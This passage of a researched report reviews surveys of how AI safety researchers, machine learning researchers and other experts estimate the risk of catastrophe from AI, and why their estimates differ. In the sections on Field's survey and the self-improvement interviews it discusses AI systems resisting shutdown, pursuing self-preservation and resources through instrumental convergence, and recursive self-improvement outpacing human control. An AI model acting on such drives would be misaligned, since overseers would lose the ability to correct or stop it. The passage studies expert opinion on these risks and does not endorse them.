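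That negative average came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI. This is consistent with the weak link between expecting AGI early and estimating a high risk, but it does not show why.

The survey asked about changes to current spending, so the answers don't show that respondents considered misaligned AI the smaller danger. One respondent explained that all the problems deserved much more support, so their answers picked out the most neglected. A reader suggested that people had also interpreted the question in two ways. Some may have wanted the whole field to grow and chosen "more" for everything, while others assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. Mixing the two could easily produce an average of −0.14.

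### Objections to the sample

The same reader objected more broadly that the organisers had selected guests who largely shared the views of "EA/Constellation/Trajan House". EA is effective altruism, Constellation is an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, and Trajan House is the Oxford office of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the Centre's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). He guessed that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. In his view, the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a set of ideas, given them memos by central members of the group, polled them, and then presented the results as agreement among the field's leaders.

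An organiser replied that the report's account of where attendees agreed was roughly accurate, but that he was struck most by how widely their views varied. That account is based on themes in memos the attendees wrote, not on a vote. The organiser accepted the point about selection as fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter thought this reply missed the objection, because several groups care about existential risk without belonging to that cluster. He listed MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study social and multi-agent risks, and a group around Anthropic that is more favourable to racing to build advanced AI. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented.

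People draw these boundaries differently. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum user aog groups Anthropic with Constellation and contrasts them with a second cluster, which includes MIRI and the pause campaigners and shares a high p(doom). The Summit's average would understate the whole field's if too few people from the second cluster attended, and overstate it if too few sceptical academics did. Ten more guests answering 80%, the average of MIRI's five respondents on misalignment in 2021, would have raised the mean from 34% to 41%, while ten more answering 5% would instead have lowered it to 30%.

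Another reader raised the more basic problem that people become AI safety leaders partly because they are already worried and, to a lesser extent, because they already expect AGI soon. People who worry about AI's present harms but do not expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The organisers had similarly warned in their report that the sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention.

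The complaint about the memos mainly concerns the answers on priorities. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the critic said the organisers had put them on the reading list. The organiser agreed that some talks stressed the same risk and that some people answered after reading the memos. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at first, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned AI received many votes, while some of the highlighted memos received fewer. The organiser also thought many guests had probably answered before reading much, though he did not have full data. Comparing early answers with late ones would help show whether the memos influenced them, but the organisers have not published that comparison.

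Because of this objection, I don't think we should treat the +0.78 as an opinion respondents formed independently of the event. The objection is weaker against the 25% median, since nobody claimed that the memos pushed people towards a particular probability.

The commenter who listed the five groups was more concerned with the word "leaders" than with who had been invited. He would call only a few people in each group leaders, and thought that an average over any gathering as large as the Summit must combine people of very different standing. He preferred to judge intellectual diversity by whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. He didn't know the guest list, but expected the Summit to get a middling score.

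### Comparing 2026 with 2021

The 25% figure falls between the medians for Bensinger's two questions, 20% and 30%, so whether it appears to have risen or fallen depends on which question is used for comparison. It is more than double the 10% median that Clarke and his colleagues found in 2020.

The two surveys also covered different outcomes. In 2021, Bensinger asked about drastic losses of the future's value from AI, with no deadline, while the 2026 Summit question covered extinction and disempowerment from any cause before 2100. A future in which AI systems hold power but human values flourish could therefore count only under the Summit question, while a catastrophe in 2150 could count only under Bensinger's.

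The surveys also drew on different groups, since CEA surveyed guests at its own event. Some people may have answered both, but the published results do not identify them, so nobody can check whether they changed their minds. Even if both groups had been random samples of the same field answering the same question, chance could produce a gap of five percentage points. The standard error of the 2026 mean, a measure of how much it would vary between random samples of that size, is about three points. Measuring a trend would require asking the same question repeatedly, either of the same people or of new samples chosen in the same way.

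## What machine learning researchers in general answer

In October 2023, 1,321 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Few of them worked on AI safety, which makes them the usual comparison group for safety researchers. Guests at the 2026 Summit answered a similar question about outcomes by 2100. Their median was five times as high, but their mean was only about twice as high.

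Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led this survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not published them by June 2026, so the most recent answers available are from 2023.

### How AI Impacts finds its respondents

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published in chosen venues, whatever their subject. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports that in 2016, 355 people answered a question about how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity, and nearly four times as many did not. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the people who had published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences the year before and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%.

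The 2023 survey covered five conferences and a journal. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) collected about 21,800 names, found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, or 15%. They offered each person $50 after a trial showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they took part.

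To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to only a random subset of participants. This also let them word the same question differently for different people and see whether the answers changed.

### Four ways of asking about catastrophe

All participants received the outcome question. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

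Each participant also received one of three direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One was how likely future AI advances were to cause it. Another was how likely it was to result from human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The third was the same as the first, but limited to the next 100 years.

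| Question (2023) | People who answered | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | shown only in a chart | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The journal article charts the means for the three direct questions but doesn't give the numbers. The 16.2% figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, and the 14.4% figure comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

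The control version has the highest median, even though losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and so cannot be more likely than the broader event in the general version. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made a catastrophe easier to imagine, much like the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom warned about in 2008.

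The mean answer to the outcome question was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general version. That looks low, because only in the outcome question did respondents have to assume that machines would surpass people at everything, which should raise the risk if it affects it at all. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably discouraged very high answers. The median was 5% for both questions, so it seems less sensitive to the format than the mean.

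The time limit made only a modest difference to the answers. Either the researchers who fear a catastrophe mostly expect it within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

News headlines in January 2024 reported these results as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. None of the four questions was about extinction alone, which Grace lists as one of the survey's main limitations. Some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability they gave.

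### Optimists who still see a risk

Of the 2023 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. So many respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% or 10% chance thought a wide range of futures was possible and did not expect disaster.

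On the direct questions, the median answer was 5% among both academics and people in industry. It was 10% among researchers who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little. Severin Field later studied whether people who know the arguments about AI safety are more concerned.

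Two tables in an appendix to the journal article appear to conflict on how much prior thought affects answers to the outcome question, so the 9% and 5% medians are safer evidence. One table suggests a much larger effect, with 71% of people who had thought a lot giving more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. The other table gives both groups a median of 5%, which means that at most half of either group can have answered above 5%.

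### Changes between 2016 and 2023

The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three published surveys. From 2022 to 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. These estimates fell even though respondents came to expect advanced AI much sooner. In 2022 they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060, and in 2023 they gave it the same chance by 2047.

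The fall in the mean may not reflect a real change of opinion. The 2023 survey added four publication venues, although researchers from the original two answered much like the rest. A bigger difference is that only 73% of 2022 respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If less worried people were more likely to give up in 2022, the earlier mean was too high.

Optimism has declined too. The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both later surveys.

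### An earlier survey of theorists and technical researchers

In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe Michie's poll and their own survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100% among five possible outcomes. These were almost identical to those AI Impacts later used, and the worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

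| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |

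Müller and Bostrom class the conference participants as theoretical and the other respondents as technical. The theoretical group gave figures about three times as high as the technical group. But Müller and Bostrom also report that the vast majority of people at the artificial general intelligence conferences did technical work, and those people gave the highest figure of all. They differed from other respondents in being interested enough in building general AI or in its risks to attend a conference on the subject. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted these conferences, so the participants knew who was running the survey.

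The mean for all respondents was 18%, but more than two thirds of the replies came from conference participants. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors are more like today's general ML researchers. Their means of 6% and 8% are close to the 9% that AI Impacts found with a similar question in 2023, which suggests that opinion among technical researchers changed little in a decade. The two earlier means are only rough, since they come from 26 and 29 replies.

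### Who does not answer

People who think a survey's subject is nonsense may refuse to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out what non-respondents believed, Müller and Bostrom sent 28 of them personal emails pressing them to take part, and three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected advanced AI later than respondents did, but three people are too few to be sure. Müller and Bostrom did not publish a similar comparison for the question about catastrophe.

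Conversely, worried people may be especially keen to answer. The Harvard study surveyed a self-selected group, people attending a public event on AI existential risk. Before the event started, they answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts general question, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take her survey, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it only "a little" or "very little", the median answer to the direct questions is still 5%.

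She also doubts that sceptics left when they saw the questions. About 15% of the people who opened the survey in 2023 left without answering anything, and the survey didn't mention extinction until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. She calculates that the median would still have been 5% even if the 5% who dropped out had all been the least worried people in the sample and another 5% of unworried people had skipped the direct question.

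The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. None of this seems to have inflated the risk figures much, since industry researchers and academics had the same median and senior researchers gave similar answers to junior ones.

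These replies are convincing evidence that safety enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median, but they cannot show what the 85% of people who never replied believe. On the outcome question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5%. A difference of nine percentage points between respondents and non-respondents is easy to imagine, but the difference would have to be much larger to bring the median close to zero.

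Grace and colleagues note one other survey with a lower figure, in which Baobao Zhang and her colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. The respondents' median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Both 2% and 5% are far below the medians for safety researchers, though the 5% is approximate, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

### The dispute over framing

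The machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich objected to the way AI Impacts had framed its questions, and Scientific American warned that the survey might be biased towards an alarmist perspective. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London have since made a fuller version of this complaint in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey and asks researchers to put a probability on extinction or disempowerment. In their view, this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks might be.

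Grace replies that her team tests for framing effects by asking the question in several ways, and that the median answer stays at 5% or 10%. Half of the respondents also rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. She agrees that the numbers are rough guesses, but thinks guesses are unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to regulate AI is already relying on a guess about how dangerous it will be. She adds that the survey disproved the common claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction.

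The survey's results on dates show how much framing can matter. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Question format also mattered. People who were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to reach a given probability expected it in half the time expected by people who were asked for its probability by fixed dates.

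Framing might distort small probabilities even more. In an experiment, Ezra Karger and his colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Those who saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who received the ordinary question. AI researchers who answer 5% may also mean a much lower probability.

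Grace thinks it unlikely that respondents gave large numbers when they meant tiny ones. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million but wanted to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them were confused in this way. She knew of only one experiment that had found such an effect, and it did not involve AI researchers. Her argument is a good answer to the concern about rounding, but researchers might still give lower estimates if they first saw examples of rare events. AI Impacts could test this by showing such examples to a random part of its next sample.

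The UCL objection is harder to answer by varying the wording, because all four of Grace's questions describe a catastrophe and ask how likely it is. The answers cannot show whether researchers would have raised the subject unprompted.

### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues instead let researchers name the danger themselves. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 randomly selected researchers with AI papers on a popular online archive. This group included scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. The team offered no payment. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, a larger sample than AI Impacts had in 2023.

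O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate than AI Impacts, but published figures differ on how much lower. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which corresponds to everyone who started their survey. Grace gives 4% for the same survey, which corresponds to the responses O'Donovan's team analysed. If AI Impacts also counted everyone who opened its survey, its rate would rise from 15% to about 18%.

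One of the questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. If existential risk were defined to include both, it would cover at most 8.4% of the answers.

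This is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for human extinction. If a hundred researchers all thought that AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and was certain to spread misinformation, all of them would name misinformation, rather than extinction, as the danger they most expect.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, some respondents gave probabilities and also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share of respondents expressing extreme concern.

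The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The 3% figure can't establish that, because the question asked about people's single greatest worry. Someone could be seriously concerned about extinction and still be more worried about war, fraud or their own job, so the figure does not show that the other 97% of researchers dismiss existential risk.

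The UCL result raises doubt about how firmly researchers hold the 5% estimate. Someone who believed there was a 5% chance of human extinction, and who weighed dangers by severity as well as likelihood, might be expected to name it first, but very few did. Some may think the danger is too distant to worry about, or expect others to deal with it. Others may never have considered the question until they had to give a number in a survey. The AI Impacts data give some support to this last explanation, since many respondents said they had thought little about the subject.

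In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of those, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to worry about hype.

### Support for slowing down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, Digital Journal, November 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That share would be surprisingly high if the respondents resembled those in earlier surveys. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, only 35% chose a slower rate, while 39% chose a faster one.

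The two questions differ, however. A researcher might want the leading companies to slow down but hope for faster progress in medicine. Opinions about speed also don't imply a particular p(doom). One person may favour a pause because they find a 2% chance of extinction intolerable, while another may accept a 20% chance because they expect enormous benefits or think a pause would let a more reckless developer take the lead.

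## Two studies of why AI experts disagree

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave higher risk estimates. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their views on AI risk and their familiarity with the main ideas in AI safety. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with those ideas. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. The survey is only weak evidence for this, partly because it included so few safety researchers.

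For a second study, Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. The main divide was between people at frontier labs and people at universities.

### Who took part in the survey

Field ran the survey during a fellowship at ERA, a programme in Cambridge, and emailed it to 1,090 people, about 10% of whom replied. Most of those emailed had published at the NeurIPS conference. The rest were about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and some AI safety researchers who had taken part in the ERA fellowship. Most of the safety researchers in the results came from that fellowship.

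Academics made up 66.3% of respondents, people in industry 16.3%, safety researchers 9.3% and others 8.1%. These percentages give whole numbers of people if the total is 86 (57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others), but not if it is 111. Probably about 25 people gave up before the question about their work, since only 87 reached the final third of the survey. The industry group could include engineers at any company that uses machine learning, so its answers are not evidence about frontier labs in particular.

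Field defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists, a definition taken from Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of safety researchers. The definition is demanding about research ability, but it does not require the AI to do most ordinary jobs.

Participants first rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short text, and rated the statements again. The statements came from interviews that the researcher Vael Gates held with AI researchers in 2022. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to arguments about AI risk, and rewrote the nine most important as the statements.

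### What the groups believed

Despite its title, Field's paper gives no p(doom) figures for any group. The closest substitute is the average agreement with each statement, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the pre-reading averages for seven of the nine statements.

| Statement | Share of all respondents agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
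|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
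| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |

The best-known result is that 78% of respondents (the figure in the paper's abstract; the results section gives 77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents could agree with this without being very worried. Another statement in the survey was that people generally overstate these risks. If the same people responded to both statements, at least a fifth must have agreed with both, as someone with a p(doom) of 1% consistently could.

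The safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the other groups to expect advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation. But they far more strongly rejected the idea that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and they were much less inclined to think AGI is too distant to worry about. So the groups may disagree less about whether AI systems will resist shutdown than about whether the resistance would succeed and how soon the question will matter.

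However, all the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. If one of the seven had changed an answer from 1 to 5, the group's average would have risen by 0.57. One unusual respondent could therefore explain the gap of about a third of a point on self-preservation, but not the gap of about two points on whether people overstate the risks.

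### Two clusters of beliefs

Field describes two outlooks among the experts. Some see AI as a "controllable tool" and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" and tend to expect it to have self-preservation drives and to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

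Field found these outlooks by drawing a network that linked two questions when their answers had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. Because this method groups statements rather than people, it shows that someone who accepts one "tool" statement is more likely than average to accept another, but it does not show that the experts fall into two camps. Field does not count how many people hold each outlook.

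It is safer to think of the two outlooks as the ends of a range than as two separate camps. A correlation of 0.25 is low enough that many people could hold a mixture of the two sets of beliefs. Answers to the statement that future AIs will be mere tools averaged 3.06, almost exactly neutral, and were typically about one point away from that average. They would have been more spread out if nearly everyone had belonged to one of two firmly opposed camps.

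Respondents' preferences about when to build AGI followed a similar pattern. Those who wanted to build it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 1.8 among those who wanted never to build it. These averages don't show which opinion came first. A person who thinks shutdown is easy has less reason to wait, but someone keen to build AGI may find reassuring arguments easier to believe.

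### How many experts know the safety literature

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to maximise a company's profits would both do better if they stayed switched on and had more money and computing power. Neither would need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. The idea is central to many arguments for AI risk because it suggests that a system could come into conflict with people even if its goal sounded harmless.

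In Field's study, 21% of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it. The true share is higher, but the paper does not give it.

Many respondents were also unfamiliar with other safety terms. A third had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Coherent extrapolated volition was the least familiar, at 77%. It is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. But 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, so some experts were also unfamiliar with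 technical terms from their own field.

Knowing a term is also different from knowing the idea behind it. Although 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% expected sufficiently advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Some respondents must therefore have expected this without knowing the term, perhaps because of films or their own reasoning. Asking people to explain the argument would have measured their understanding better.

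### How strongly knowledge and concern go together

Field found mostly weak links between familiarity and belief. The strongest was that experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that we can always turn AIs off. The correlation was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. The correlation with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, or about 5% of the variation. Familiarity with any of the three safety concepts in this analysis was almost unrelated to agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.09. Knowledge of the safety literature therefore probably doesn't explain why 77% of the experts agreed with that statement.

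Of the people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, also compared with 41% of the others. But if 21% of the 111 people knew instrumental convergence well, that group had only about 23 people, and about seven of them held this view. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 12 percentage points between a group that small and the rest.

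Safety researchers may explain much of the relationship, because knowing terms like instrumental convergence is part of their job and they are much more worried than the other respondents. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, and that familiarity made no difference to opinions among safety researchers or among everyone else. The difference between the two groups would still produce a correlation of about −0.2 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that risks are overstated, nearly as strong as the −0.23 in the survey. For the statement about turning AIs off, the same assumptions give about −0.18, compared with the actual −0.30, so some of that relationship would remain. Recalculating the correlations without the safety researchers would be a simple check.

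### Whether knowledge causes concern

Even a strong correlation would have several possible explanations. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, as Field suggests. Or people who are already worried may seek out the literature, while those who think the subject is nonsense see no reason to learn its vocabulary. Grace and colleagues gave a similar warning about the pattern in their own survey. Similar patterns occur in subjects where the sceptics are right. People who can explain the theory of homeopathy are probably more likely than average to believe in it, but that doesn't mean reading more homeopathic textbooks would persuade most doubters.

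A third factor may also cause both knowledge and concern. A student whose friends work on AI safety is likely to pick up both their vocabulary and worries. Expecting AGI soon could have the same effect, because it gives people a reason to worry and to read about the subject. The survey offers some evidence for this. The belief that AGI is too far away to worry about had a correlation of 0.33 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which is stronger than the link between instrumental convergence and the latter belief. But the first statement itself mentions worry, so the two questions partly measure the same attitude.

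A one-time survey can show how closely two things are correlated. It can also rule out some simple explanations. For example, some people who knew about instrumental convergence still thought of AI as a tool without goals, so unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot explain all scepticism. But a one-time survey cannot show whether the reading or the worry came first. To find out, researchers could follow a class of doctoral students for several years, or compare people who had by chance heard more or less about the subject.

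Field's survey did include a small experiment of the second kind. It randomly gave each participant one of four texts: an excerpt from Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Bill Joy's warning *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or, as a baseline, a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Participants were slightly more concerned on average afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts' effects did not differ significantly.

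This result is weak evidence against the theory that ignorance explains the sceptics' views. With 87 people and four texts, each text had about 22 readers, so the study could have detected only a large change. Five minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for years of study. The written objections are more informative, because some respondents had clearly understood what they read and rejected it. One compared a text's forecast to the old claim that computers would match human intelligence once they had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Another complained that the forecast extended past trends without allowing for a plateau. These people disagreed with the premises, so more familiarity with the terminology might not have changed their minds.

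Longer conversations may have more effect. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, explaining the main arguments for AI risk to each and discussing their objections for 40 to 60 minutes. When Gates wrote to them five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. This suggests hearing the arguments can change people's views, at least when someone is there to answer questions. But the researchers judged the effect on themselves, there was no comparison group, and the question did not cover whether they had become more or less worried.

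### Twenty-five interviews about automating AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger's 2025 interviews were about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. If each round were faster than the last, progress might become too fast for people to understand or control. Some researchers call this scenario an intelligence explosion.

The sample consisted of nine academics, seven researchers at frontier labs, four former frontier lab researchers, three people elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits. Participants came from organisations including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley. The interviewers looked for leading researchers with varied opinions, deliberately including people who disagreed with the prevailing view, and asked each participant to suggest others who might see things differently.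 This non-random selection is a sensible way to collect a wide range of arguments, but the share of participants holding an opinion is not an estimate of how common that opinion is.

Participants in the study described what they expected and how worried they were. None of the 14 main questions asked for a probability or a date, so the study gives no p(doom) figures and does not compare timelines in years.

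Nearly all of them thought AI could come to improve itself, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility. Most of the frontier lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements to existing methods. The academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even human experts find it hard to recognise such ideas in advance. Others expected a shortage of computing power or good data to slow progress.

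A frontier lab researcher gave a more specific timeline, based on the length of task that AI systems complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The researcher thought this length had been doubling every four months and would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings. Five doublings at that rate would take 20 months, until about spring 2027. But not all academics expected slow progress. The student who doubted that AI would have groundbreaking ideas expected it to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

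Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would make other risks worse, since faster progress would also bring forward dangers such as misuse. Those with little concern were mostly academics, but at least four of the nine academics must have been among the 20 who rated the risk highly. Academics and lab staff were therefore far from completely divided, and they differed more clearly on whether there was an obvious path to self-improvement than on whether it would be dangerous.

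AI companies' plans have changed since then. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes several new companies working on self-improving AI, including one called Recursive that advertises this as its purpose, and reports that the major frontier companies are pursuing it too. Academics who doubted in 2025 that anyone would soon attempt this may have changed their minds, but these interviews can't show whether they have.

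### Why lab and university researchers might differ

Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Some lab researchers had seen models improve quickly at their own companies, and remembered confident predictions of failure that proved wrong. They also said their employers encouraged discussion of self-improvement. In universities, decades of broken promises about AI have made people wary, and a few participants thought an academic who raised the subject could lose their reputation or funding.

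Other explanations give less reason to trust the labs' view. People who already believe in rapid progress may be more likely to leave academia for a frontier lab, and companies that depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate what their technology will do. Outsiders should give lab researchers' opinions extra weight if those researchers have seen better evidence, but not if the labs have simply recruited believers.

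People who have left the labs could help separate these explanations. If their opinions stayed the same after they left, pressure from an employer would be a less likely explanation. The study included only four such people, and their views on the path to self-improvement were mixed.

The other groups are not much larger. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers (86%) and four of the nine academics (44%) thought the path was clear. If employer made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in eight. Location may also matter. Participants familiar with Chinese and European research described more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley, so an apparent difference between employers could partly be due to location.

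The classification of the answers is also uncertain, because one person developed the categories, using AI to help sort the transcripts, and the team did not measure whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. For these reasons, the interviews are much better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how far the average lab researcher differs from the average academic.

### The safeguards they favoured

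The interviewers asked about "red lines", meaning limits that AI developers must not cross or that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One example was an international treaty forbidding AI systems to copy or improve themselves without human involvement. Participants disagreed about whether such limits were a good idea, and even supporters saw practical problems. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, might have little to do with the real danger, while a vague one would be hard to enforce. Several people also worried that a limit could take effect too early and block useful research, or too late to be of any use.

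Almost all participants favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without being asked. They suggested requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they had automated and to reveal more about the systems they used internally. One participant argued that this would let governments adjust their response as they learned more. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems for their own use. The public might then not know how capable those systems were without a reporting requirement.

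## Forecasting panels that set AI experts beside superforecasters

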